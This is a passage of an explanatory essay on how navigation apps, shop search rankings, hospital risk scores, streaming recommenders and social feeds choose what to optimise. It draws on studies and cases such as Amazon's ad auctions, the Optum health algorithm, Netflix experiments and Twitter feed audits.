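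Since January 2025, New York has charged most cars an actual toll of $9 a day to enter Manhattan at or below 60th Street at peak hours. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026) calls this the largest direct US test of Pigou's idea, though a flat daily charge only roughly approximates *f* × ℓ′(*f*). Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, used Google Maps data to estimate that speeds inside the zone rose by 11%, with little effect on air quality or consumer spending. Traffic also sped up outside the zone, especially on roads leading to it. Each untolled trip gained only a little, but there were so many that together they account for most of the benefit to drivers.

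Speeds rose far more in the zone than on Google's targeted roads. The two figures come from different places and methods, but a gap is unsurprising because a toll can lead people to take the train or stay at home, whereas Google's experiment only moved cars from one road to another.

### People who never asked for directions

Residents want quiet streets and clean air, schools want safe crossings, and road authorities want through traffic on the roads they built for it. The travel time that an app minimizes doesn't measure any of this. Bellenguez and colleagues point out that an app may send long-distance traffic down a residential street to save a negligible amount of time, and that thousands of such trips bring noise, danger and repair bills. They also note that the driver and the resident can be the same person at different times of day.

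There are many reports of navigation apps sending traffic through small towns and villages. In Tremuson, a Breton town of fewer than 2,200 people beside a busy expressway, the mayor told AlgorithmWatch that apps send cars and lorries through the centre as soon as delays appear, and sometimes when the main road is hardly congested. In the Swiss canton of Uri, when queues form at the Gotthard tunnel, navigation systems send transit traffic through the villages in the valley, where it blocks buses, deliveries and emergency vehicles. In February 2023, the canton received a petition for protection signed by more than 3,000 people, according to *Who Breathes the Detour?* (Zeiter, Riehl and Kouvelas, 2026).

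I trust residents' accounts of the traffic outside their windows, but they can't tell how much of it navigation apps caused. Drivers took shortcuts long before smartphones, and the sociologist Antoine Courmont told AlgorithmWatch that the apps have merely expanded the practice.

Separating the two would require counting cars on the same streets with and without the app's diversions, perhaps by switching the diversions on and off on alternate days, as Google did. Google's experiment comes closest, but Google reported speeds and fuel use, which are poor measures of noise or safety outside a school. Google also chose alternative routes on similar types of road, which probably kept diverted cars off most small streets.

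Models disagree about whether navigation apps move traffic off main roads or onto them. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2018 study from the University of California, Berkeley, in which new jams formed on alternative routes once 20% of drivers followed an app around a jam. Cornacchia and colleagues instead found that apps drew traffic towards main roads. In Florence, the share of emissions on motorways and other high-capacity roads rose from 18% with no app users to 36% when everyone used one. But the researchers requested routes for future dates, so the apps relied on typical traffic and could not react to an accident or a sudden queue, which is when towns like Tremuson complain. Both findings could be right, since apps may keep cars on the main road in normal traffic but send them through the village when the main road is jammed.

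More cars harm some people in a village more than others. Zeiter and colleagues note that roadside pollution typically falls back towards background levels within a few hundred metres. They built a simulation that tracks pollution from exhaust pipes to homes in six Gotthard villages, so that planners can compare measures by what residents breathe. The simulation can help estimate the harm from traffic, but it does not measure the effect navigation apps have had.

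### What towns, companies and France have tried

Towns can discourage shortcuts by lowering speed limits from 50 to 30 km/h, building chicanes and speed bumps, or banning heavy lorries and non-residents. A volunteer who works with French towns on Waze's behalf told AlgorithmWatch that the algorithm eventually detects the lower speeds and stops favouring the road. In Tremuson, road repairs and traffic calming were not enough. Speed bumps also slow residents, and the cars may go through the next town instead. Uri has closed motorway ramps and reduced speeds on the motorway to make leaving it less attractive.

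Towns can also try to correct the app's data. Through the Waze for Cities programme, they report roadworks and closures and receive traffic data in return. Rungis, a town of about 5,600 people next to a huge wholesale market, found that Waze had misclassified its streets and did not account for a new bypass. Six months after the town began working with Waze, a councillor told AlgorithmWatch that some residents and shopkeepers saw an improvement and others saw no change. He thought the programme must work better for bigger cities, because small towns can rarely spare the staff.

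Companies have added fuel use to the objective. Google reports that 45 million people in Brazil took one of its fuel-efficient routes in September 2025. Google's *New Maps updates to help you get around Europe more sustainably* describes alerts for drivers about to enter a low-emission zone and compares the savings from fuel-efficient routes to taking more than 630,000 petrol cars off the road for a year. These are the company's own estimates. Savings on single trips don't simply add up because, as *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* (2026) explains, when many drivers choose fuel-efficient routes, they change the congestion those routes depend on. In the Italian simulations, TomTom's eco-routing followed much the same pattern as the ordinary services. In Rome, its emissions reduction peaked when 70% of drivers used it, a higher share than for any other service, and it was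 not among the four services that eventually raised the city's emissions above the level with no app.

France has tried regulation, with a decree of August 2022 that aims to "avoid encouraging massive use of secondary roads for through traffic". Local authorities can use a national database, BD Topo, to mark which sections of secondary road are suitable as relief routes. Any navigation company can look them up, so a small town doesn't have to negotiate with each company separately. According to Bellenguez and colleagues, the rules also require apps to display pollution levels and include a 10% threshold for time savings on secondary routes. If a shortcut has to save at least a tenth of the journey time, an app could no longer send drivers through a village to save one minute in thirty. When AlgorithmWatch examined the decree in 2023, it was too early to tell whether the decree had changed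 traffic.

### Counting what the traveller lost

Navigation apps also suggest where to go, and these suggestions can fail to serve even the traveller's own interests. A system that ranks restaurants by popularity may send someone across town for a meal that isn't worth the drive. In August 2026, *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* proposed instead scoring suggestions by the enjoyment of the activity minus the time and money spent getting there.

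Suppose Ana would get 9 points of enjoyment from a restaurant across town but lose 6 to the trip, while a nearby café would give her 6 points and the trip would take away 1. The restaurant leaves her with 3 points and the café with 5. A system that considers only enjoyment recommends the restaurant. A system that applies only the first of the proposal's two tests, whether the trip is likely to be worth making at all, might recommend it too. The second test measures *regret*, the difference in points between the best available option and the recommended one, which is 2 here. If the expected regret is above a set limit, the system has to recommend something else or make no recommendation.

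The proposal's evidence comes from a simulated city with 250 travellers. An ordinary recommender left 39.7% of them worse off than they would have been without it, and 43.8% better off. With the regret test, 31.3% were worse off and 51.8% better off, and the system withheld its recommendation 45% of the time. Even a recommender given travellers' exact preferences left 27.8% worse off, partly because it did not account for congestion.

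Real apps would have to estimate enjoyment from ratings and other feedback, which are flawed proxies. Their operators would also have to accept making fewer recommendations. The score counts only the traveller's regret, so a trip through Tremuson could pass the test no matter how many people it woke.

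## Whom does a ranked list serve?

A driver usually follows the one route that an app suggests, but someone who searches for a web page, a lamp or a job candidate gets a list, and the items near the top get most of the attention. People search with a purpose, which makes a good ranking easier to describe than a good video feed: the ranking puts whatever serves that purpose first. But the company that orders the list and the businesses that pay to appear on it have their own purposes.

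### A warning from Google's founders

Brin and Page, then doctoral students at Stanford, described a prototype search engine called Google in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998). In an appendix on advertising, they predicted that search engines funded by advertisers would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

"The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine" (Brin and Page, 1998) describes a prototype of Google that ranked pages partly by PageRank, which estimates a page's importance from the links that lead to it. The first result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. Brin and Page argued that a search engine that sold advertising to phone companies would struggle to justify that result to them.

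Brin and Page also noticed that bad results can be profitable for a search engine. One major search engine did not return a large airline's home page to people who searched for the airline's name, and the airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that search. A better search engine would have made the advertisement unnecessary. They accepted that some advertisers would always pay, because they had something new to offer or wanted to win customers from a rival.

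Hidden bias worried Brin and Page more than open advertising. A search engine could slightly raise the scores of friendly companies and slightly lower those of competitors. This takes only one more term in a weighted scoring rule, and a user who sees only the finished list can't tell the adjustment from a difference in relevance. Brin and Page concluded that the world needed a competitive search engine that was transparent and academic. They based the warning on incentives and a few anecdotes. Their company, Google, later became the market leader in online advertising.

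### How paid placement enters a shop's results

Amazon is now the third-largest online advertising company, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Faces Billions in Penalties From Potential FTC Ad Suit* (2026). Its video ads, display ads, and the sponsored products among its search results brought in $68.6 billion in 2025.

Sellers compete for those places in an auction that takes place each time someone searches. Amazon (2026) explains that its software first cuts the candidates, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them, to fewer than a thousand by removing the less relevant ones. It then scores each remaining advertisement on a combination of its relevance and the seller's bid, which is the most the seller will pay for a click. Amazon does not give the formula. A common one in the industry multiplies the bid by the predicted chance of a click. Suppose a shopper searches for a bicycle lamp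 and two sellers bid:

| Advertised product | Bid per click | Chance of a click | Bid × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helmet | $2.00 | 0.01 | $0.020 |
| Lamp | $0.80 | 0.04 | $0.032 |

The lamp wins with less than half the helmet's bid. Amazon reports that about 92% of the sponsored products it selected in 2024 did not have the highest bid, and that the average winner's bid ranked about 128th. It offers these figures as evidence that it puts relevance ahead of money. But sellers pay only for clicks, so the last column is also the most the shop can expect to earn by showing each advertisement once, and a shop that cared only about advertising revenue would show the lamp too.

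Amazon also estimates that shoppers are 58% more likely to see advertisements for products they would consider under its method than under a ranking by bid alone. Comparing each advertisement with the unpaid result it pushed down the page would be more useful to the shopper. Amazon argues that advertising helps people find new products, which rarely surfaced in its early search results because those favoured products with many reviews and sales. People looking for phone cables saw the same cables that had sold well for years, until advertisements introduced them to portable chargers. Ranking by past behaviour does have this weakness, though a shop could also give new products some exposure for free.

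### The cases against Amazon

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, has brought two cases that bear on these rankings. The first is an antitrust case from September 2023, and the second is a case from August 2026 about the prices advertisers pay.

In their antitrust complaint, the FTC (2023) and a group of states allege that Amazon filled its once-relevant search results with advertisements. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and then chief executive, allegedly told executives to accept more irrelevant advertisements, which staff called "defects". According to a passage of the complaint quoted by Fortune (2023), the reason was that advertising brought in more revenue than Amazon lost by making shopping worse. If that is right, the company knew about the conflict that Brin and Page had described and accepted it for the money. The complaint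 quotes internal documents, but the FTC's lawyers chose the quotations.

Much of the antitrust case concerns prices. The FTC alleges that when Amazon finds a seller's product cheaper on another site, it can bury the seller's offer in search results or remove it from the "Buy Box", the display with the "Add to Cart" button. The Buy Box is in effect a ranked list with one place, and nearly 98% of Amazon's sales go through it. The FTC and the states say the practices cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. The trade publication Digital Commerce 360 reported that Amazon told the court the practices "benefit consumers and are the essence of competition".

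Judge John Chun let the case go ahead in 2024 but dismissed some of the states' claims (Fortune, 2024). He later set the trial for 29 March 2027 (MLex, *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*, 2025) and will decide the case without a jury. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that both sides answered each other's last major pretrial requests on 25 November 2026 and have until 23 December to reply. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether to keep the trial date, so it could still change. No court has yet decided whether Amazon's advertisements harmed shoppers.

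The advertising case, which the FTC and 22 states filed on 31 August 2026, depends on how the auction sets prices. In a second-price auction, the winner pays just enough to beat the next bidder. Value Added Resource's *FTC, 22 States Say Amazon Secretly Charged $20B+ In Ad Auction Surcharges* repeats an example from Amazon's training materials in which sellers bid $0.75, $0.60 and $0.45, and the winner pays about $0.61.

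The FTC alleges that in 2019 Amazon began adding a hidden surcharge, which it called a "soft reserve price". Amazon describes this as an estimate of what the place on the page is worth. The winner pays the soft reserve or their own bid, whichever is lower. In the training example, a soft reserve of $0.70 would raise the price from $0.61 to $0.70, and a soft reserve of $0.80 would raise it to $0.75, the winner's own bid. According to the FTC, the share of winners who paid their full bid for a sponsored product rose from 30–40% in 2021 to about 80% in 2024. Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%* reports a further allegation that Amazon secretly raised some prices by as much as 250%.

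Amazon replies that reserve prices are common, that no advertiser pays more than their bid, and that advertisers base their bids on their results, regardless of what they have read about the auction. It adds that between 2019 and 2024 the average price of a click stayed flat after inflation, while the average winning bid fell by 50%. Amazon attributes the lower bids to its focus on relevance. But if bids halve and the price stays flat, the price doubles as a share of the bid, which is roughly what the FTC complains of.

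The parties also disagree about whether shoppers paid higher prices as a result. The FTC's chairman says that sellers largely passed the higher costs on to consumers. Amazon answers that the complaint contains no evidence of higher consumer prices and that the proposed compensation would go to advertisers.

### Clicks or purchases

A shop with no advertisers still has to choose what its ranking model learns to predict. *Clicks Versus Conversion* shows how much that choice can matter through a twelve-day test at Digitec Galaxus, a Swiss retailer with more than 25 million products. The test covered the row of up to 16 similar items on each product page. Engineers trained three models with the same inputs and equal amounts of data. One predicted clicks, another additions to the basket, and the third orders.

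The model trained on orders increased the value of sales compared with a plain ordering by similarity. Its gain was more than five times that of the model trained on clicks. Switching from one target to another took only a few lines of code.

The click model and the order model both gave most importance to how similarly shoppers had behaved towards two products. After that, the click model relied on star ratings and on how many people visited a product's page, while the order model relied on past sales and on whether this shopper had already seen the product. A similar share of clicks led to products that were new to the shopper under all three models, even though the order model might be expected to keep showing people things they already knew.

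Shops often train on clicks because they have so many of them. That advantage didn't help here because more click data no longer improved the click model, as earlier tests had shown. A smaller shop with few orders might get a different result.

An order is better evidence of what a shopper wants than a click is, because it costs money, but it is still a proxy. The experimenters reported clicks, basket additions, orders and sales value, but not returns or satisfaction. Sales value also rises more when a shopper buys an expensive lamp than when they buy a cheap one that would have done just as well.

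### What shoppers gain from a personalized list

A ranking designed to sell can still be good for shoppers. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024) studied a large randomized experiment in which an online retailer showed some customers a personalized ranking and others a single list of bestsellers. Customers with personalized rankings looked at more products and bought more.

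More purchases are good for the retailer. To find out whether customers also benefited, the three economists modeled how people search and choose, then estimated *consumer surplus*, roughly the value people get from what they buy minus what it costs them. Personalization increased it substantially. The economists also inferred from the rankings that the retailer's objective gave some weight to profit. Customers gained anyway, perhaps because a retailer that wants them to return has a reason to show them things they like.

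*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* points out that the gains were uneven. Suppose, for example, that seven in ten of a furniture shop's customers want a grey sofa, and the bestseller list puts it first. Personalizing the list helps only the other three, who no longer have to scroll past grey sofas to find a green one. An average gain could also hide losses for some people, such as those whose taste the system has misjudged.

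This experiment is the best evidence here that ranking by predicted behaviour can help the people who use the list. But its estimate relies on revealed preference, since the model infers how much someone values a sofa from what they looked at and bought. A bestseller list is also a weak baseline. A ranking can beat it by a wide margin and still leave customers worse off than a ranking that ignores profit.

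### Matches for people who already have them

On a recruitment site, the items in the list are people, and they have an interest in where they appear. Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, studied Wantedly Visit, a job-matching service run by a Tokyo company. The service shows recruiters a ranked list of candidates for each job. A recruiter may send a candidate a message, known as a scout, and a match occurs if the candidate replies. The service used to rank candidates by

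chance of a match = chance of a scout × chance of a reply to it

Ranking candidates by their chance of a match produces the most matches in total, but it favours people who were likely to find a match anyway. Suppose three recruiters each look at only one candidate. Bea has a 0.30 chance of matching with each of them, and Carl has a 0.25 chance. The ranking puts Bea first for all three, so the expected total is 0.90 matches and nobody sees Carl. If one recruiter saw Carl instead, the expected total would fall only to 0.85, and Carl would have a 0.25 chance of a match instead of none.

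Wantedly had a commercial reason to care about Carl. Users with very few recent matches were much more likely to stop using the service, while for users who already had several, another match made little difference. The researchers therefore added a bonus to the scores of candidates who had recently received fewer than three scouts:

new score = old score + *β* × *γ*ⁿ

Here *β* is the size of the bonus, *n* is the number of times the candidate has already appeared near the top of recruiters' lists, and *γ* is a number below 1 that shrinks the bonus with each appearance. With *β* at 0.1 and *γ* at 0.4, Carl's first score is 0.35, which beats Bea's 0.30. After he has appeared at the top of one list, his score falls to 0.29 and Bea comes first again. Candidates whose original score was too low got no bonus, because a recruiter was unlikely to choose them even if they appeared prominently.

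The researchers tested the new ranking for four weeks in November and December 2025, with about 3,000 recruiters in each group. The odds that a user would stop logging in were about 4% lower among the roughly 20,000 users shown to recruiters with the new ranking. But a difference at least this large would appear about 13% of the time even if the ranking had no effect (p = 0.128), so the result is inconclusive. There were 5.4% more matches, but this difference was also not statistically significant. There was no sign that more companies left.

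Many users appeared in the lists of recruiters from both groups, which blurs the comparison. Restricting it to users who appeared in only one group's lists gave a similar estimate, a 5% reduction in departures, but the smaller sample made it even less certain. The researchers also didn't check whether the people who received the bonus got more scouts or matches, so they couldn't have been sure why departures fell even if the drop had been clear.

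The target has another problem. The experiment counted people as having left if they had been active in the previous four weeks but did not log in during the test. Someone who has just found a job may also stop logging in, so if Carl left the service, it could mean that it failed him or that it worked.

### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

The best-known case of a wrongly chosen target comes from American hospitals. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial program that ranked patients for extra help, such as additional nursing and easier access to appointments. They cited industry estimates that such programs were applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The patient records date from 2013 to 2015, so the findings describe the software of that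 time.

The hospital in the study wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. The program gave each patient a risk score, but its developer had trained it to predict how much the patient's care would cost in the coming year. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for extra help and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

Cost looks like a sensible proxy because sick people usually need more care and insurers already keep detailed records of it. The program also predicted cost well, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But at the same score, Black patients were sicker. At the threshold for automatic selection, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

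Both findings can be true because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care, such as transport and time off work, and to differences in trust and in how doctors treat patients. The program correctly predicted that a Black patient who got less care would cost less, and the hospital read the lower number as a sign of better health. The program did not use race as an input, so removing it could not have solved the problem.

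To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The share of Black patients among automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. When a model predicted total cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of the 3% of patients it ranked highest. When it predicted the number of active chronic conditions, they made up 26.7%. The program's developer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. With the original score, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A target that combined cost with health reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

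The corrected target is also a proxy. A doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the records, so people with poor access to care will still look healthier than they are. The sickest patients are also not always the ones extra nursing would help most.

Journalists identified the program as Impact Pro, made by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. In October 2019 New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth to stop using Impact Pro unless the company could show that the program did not discriminate. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule against discrimination through software that supports decisions about patients' care. From May 2025 the rule required hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to identify tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. A hospital that checked only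 whether its tools used race as an input would have passed Impact Pro, because the bias came from the program's target.

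## Does what people do on a platform show what they want?

The hospital program's users read low spending as a sign of good health. Companies that run feeds and streaming services similarly read a click, a reply or an hour of viewing as a sign that someone wants more of the same. They are often right, but the exceptions are hard to identify.

### The case for watching what people do

Economists have traditionally trusted revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people choose, more than stated ones. Milli and colleagues give two reasons for this. People's answers may not predict what they do, and people may adjust their answers to suit whoever is asking. If someone says in a survey that she loves documentaries but watches a baking contest every night, both her answer and her viewing are evidence of her taste, but only the viewing took up her time.

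Some of the best recent evidence for this view comes from Netflix. Its subscribers pay a flat fee, so prices can't show how much they value a particular film. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) instead studies the viewing choices of about 2 million American subscribers over 35 days in early 2025.

A good recommender system often suggests things that people would have watched anyway, so counting the plays that follow a recommendation exaggerates its effect. The researchers built a model that scores each title for each viewer by how well it fits what the viewer has watched before, and adds a bonus if Netflix recommended it. The higher the score, the more likely the viewer is to pick that title over the others or over watching nothing. To separate the bonus from the viewer's taste, the researchers used the random variation that Netflix includes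 in its recommendations so it can learn from the results. They also checked the model against an experiment in which Netflix showed certain kinds of title more often to randomly chosen groups of about a million people. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

They then used the model to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender system.

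| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, a standard method of ten years ago | −4% | +37.5% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Engagement here means the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of the squared viewing shares of all titles, which is high when a few titles account for most viewing. The current system gets more people to watch something and spreads their viewing over more titles than the two older methods would.

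The researchers also asked why people are much more likely to watch a title Netflix recommends to them than an average subscriber is to watch it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference arises because Netflix picks people who were already more likely to watch. Another 42% arises because those people respond more strongly to the recommendation than the average subscriber would. Only 7% comes from the effect a recommendation would have on anyone. This supports the view that the system works mainly by finding the right audience, though people can also respond strongly to a recommendation because they find it hard to resist.

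*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 8.56 million Netflix subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix gave one group each improvement to its recommendations as engineers released it, and kept another group on the old version. The first group watched 0.37% more hours, played 0.62% more titles and watched something on 0.21% more days. The gains are small, but they come from only two months of routine updates to a mature system.

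It is less clear that people liked what they watched any better. They gave 0.57% more positive "thumbs" ratings, about the same as the increase in plays. The share of plays that earned a positive thumb fell slightly, as did the share watched for at least half an hour. The researchers suggest that better recommendations led people to play extra titles they would otherwise have skipped, and that people liked these a little less. They conclude that subscribers found more good titles, and that the average title was about as good as before.

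Both studies measure choice and engagement, which are not the same as welfare. Zielnicki and colleagues expressly decline to say how much the recommendations are worth to viewers, because their model doesn't show why a recommendation works. A recommendation might tell a viewer about a film she will love, or it might offer her a tolerable one when she is too tired to look for something else. Netflix counts an extra hour of viewing as a success in either case, because it uses engagement as a proxy for whether members will keep subscribing. Netflix also employed or paid everyone who worked on the two studies.

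### A well-meaning platform and a divided user

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that bad recommendations have a deeper cause than advertising. They imagine a platform whose operator wants only to make users happy but can see only what users do.

They compare the operator to the host of a party. A guest absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of crisps, and the host refills it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves crisps or wishes someone would move them out of reach, even as he starts on the second helping.

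Kleinberg and colleagues turn this into a mathematical model in which each user has two selves. The *impulsive self* reacts only to the current item, and if that item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. The *reflective self* thinks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform and, whenever the impulsive self isn't in control, whether to leave.

Suppose that after each item there is a probability *q* that the reflective self will still gain something from the next one. The user always sees a first item, sees a second worthwhile item with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on. The expected number of worthwhile items is therefore

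1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*)

Once the reflective self has had enough, the user gains nothing more, but can't leave until the impulsive self lets go. After each item, the impulsive self carries on with probability *p*. The expected number of unwanted items is

*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = *p*/(1 − *p*)

This sum starts at *p* rather than 1 because the user can leave at once if the last worthwhile item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. Adding the two sums gives

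expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

To find out whether the visit was worthwhile, let *v* be the average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested, and *W* the value of whatever the user would otherwise have done with the time. Each worthwhile item brings a net gain of *v* − *W*, and each unwanted item costs *W*:

expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

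For example, if an item is worth 2, the time it takes is worth 1 elsewhere, and *q* is 0.8, the user gets five worthwhile items on average, with a net gain of 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the content becomes harder to stop watching.

| *p* | Worthwhile items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | +4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | +1 |
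| 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |

The 14-item session in the last row never happens, because the reflective self foresees the loss and stays away. An operator who raised *p* gradually would see sessions grow from 5 items to 10, and might well conclude that people liked the platform more and more, until users suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only *p* changes, the value of *p* that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with a net benefit of zero.

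A session of ten items can also benefit the user. If *p* is 0 and *q* rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the user again sees ten items on average, but all ten are worthwhile and the net benefit is 10. An operator who looks only at average session length can't tell this platform from the one where the user gains nothing.

### Crisps and salad

Kleinberg and colleagues argue against treating all engagement as suspect. Some content is like crisps and some is like salad, and a host can safely refill an empty salad bowl. The same rise in engagement can be bad for users when the content is like crisps and good for them when it is like salad.

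Content that is hard to put down is often more enjoyable too. Suppose that in the example above an item's value rises with its pull, so that *v* = 2 + *p*. The net benefit is 5 at *p* = 0. It rises to 6.5 at *p* = 0.5, because the five worthwhile items are better and there is only one unwanted item, then falls to 0.5 at *p* = 0.9. An operator who removed all the pull would therefore leave the user worse off than at *p* = 0.5.

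Engagement can mislead even when nobody loses self-control. Someone who wants to mend a bicycle could learn how from one short, clear video or from a long series that spreads the same advice thinly. The series produces more engagement because it takes her longer to learn the same thing. Kleinberg and colleagues show that in their model, when the content with the highest engagement isn't the best for users, it must either have more pull than the best content or hold their interest for longer while giving them less value per item. If no content has much pull and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing users' benefit.

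An operator can look at other behaviour to find out whether its content keeps people longer than they want to stay. If sessions get longer but fewer people choose to visit, it probably does. The operator can also show a reminder to take a break. People who still want to watch will carry on, while those who were only finding it hard to stop may leave. If autoplay raises viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably harder to stop watching. An operator can also ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed.

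By this reasoning, Netflix's 0.21% increase in days on which users played something is better evidence of benefit than its 0.37% increase in hours. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, whereas either self can prolong the visit. But real people often open an app out of habit, so the number of visits is also an imperfect measure of reflective choice.

The model also assumes, optimistically, that users can predict how much they will gain or lose from a visit, and so never keep using a platform that is bad for them on average. Someone who always believes that she will watch just one more clip might keep returning at *p* = 0.9 and lose 4 each time. The model leaves out habits that grow stronger with use. Kleinberg and colleagues don't try to show how common crisps are on real platforms. That would take evidence of both how people use particular content and what they say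 about it.

### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

Milli and colleagues collected evidence of both what people do and what they want in their February 2023 audit of Twitter, which compared the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 users. The users said, for each post, whether they wanted to be shown posts like it. X has since replaced that ranking system, so the results describe the old one, but few studies have compared people's behaviour and wishes so directly.

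The table gives the difference between the ranked feed and the chronological one in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much posts in the chronological feed varied. If the scores followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 SD would move an average post ahead of another 18% of posts, and a rise of 0.06 SD ahead of another 2%.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 SD |
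| Author's hostility to the opposing political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side after reading | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's wish to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 SD |
| Reader's wish to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. When asked, though, people preferred the ranking only slightly overall and disfavoured its choice of political posts. The ranking also increased the anger expressed in the political posts people saw by 0.75 SD.

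The ranked feed left readers feeling somewhat happier (0.12 SD), but also angrier (0.27 SD), sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for whether users come back, but a strong reaction of any kind may keep people reading.

Across all posts, Twitter's engagement predictions picked ones that people wanted slightly more than the newest posts, so engagement carried some information about what people wanted. But a chronological feed doesn't try to predict what anyone will like, so 0.06 SD is a small improvement for a system that does little besides make such predictions.

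The sample limits how far these results apply. Milli and colleagues recruited people through a website for paid online tasks, and 53% were under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Democrats were also overrepresented. Participants answered the same questions about some twenty posts, which may have made them impatient. The researchers dropped people who failed attention checks. They also had the language model GPT-4 judge the posts' emotions and politics, and its judgments broadly matched the readers'.

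### A feed that gives people what they ask for

The researchers then built a third feed from the posts they had collected. Each post scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want it. Each user's feed consisted of their ten highest-scoring posts, with ties broken at random.

The feed based on what people said they wanted contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing posts by the other political side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The new feed also had no significant advantage over Twitter's ranking in how readers felt about either side after reading.

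A Democrat who sees fewer insults aimed at Democrats may have a more pleasant evening, which has some value. But she also hears less from Republicans and still sees the insults aimed at them. Following users' stated preferences may therefore not help them understand their opponents.

Milli and colleagues contrast this with earlier Facebook research that defined people's own group by race or religion. In that research, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Perhaps people favour their own race or religion without meaning to, and would rather not, whereas many favour their own party on purpose. If so, people who reflected would correct the first bias but not the second.

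The experiment couldn't show what a full-scale version would do. It had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked around half of them. Polite posts from the other side may have been scarce. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile posts sharply reduced hostility without increasing people's exposure to their own side. That variant no longer relied only on what users wanted, because the researchers had decided that less hostility was better.

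### When a reply means "no"

A newer study suggests one way engagement can mislead a ranking system. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. The participants installed a browser extension that collected their "For You" feed and the posts from accounts they followed, and filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and tolerance.

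The researchers used a language model to label the values that each post expressed. They then estimated how each value affected the algorithm's likelihood of promoting a post from a followed account into the "For You" feed. Posts that expressed tradition or obedience to rules were more likely to be promoted, while posts that expressed caring or dependability were less likely.

Finally, they compared these patterns with each person's own ranking of the values. The measure was a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and around 0 if they are unrelated. People's own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with the values that the algorithm promoted. People had chosen to follow accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm tended to promote the posts that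 fitted those values less well.

The difference between political parties was large, and so was the difference between kinds of engagement.

| Values compared with the user's own | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts that users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts that users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts that users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

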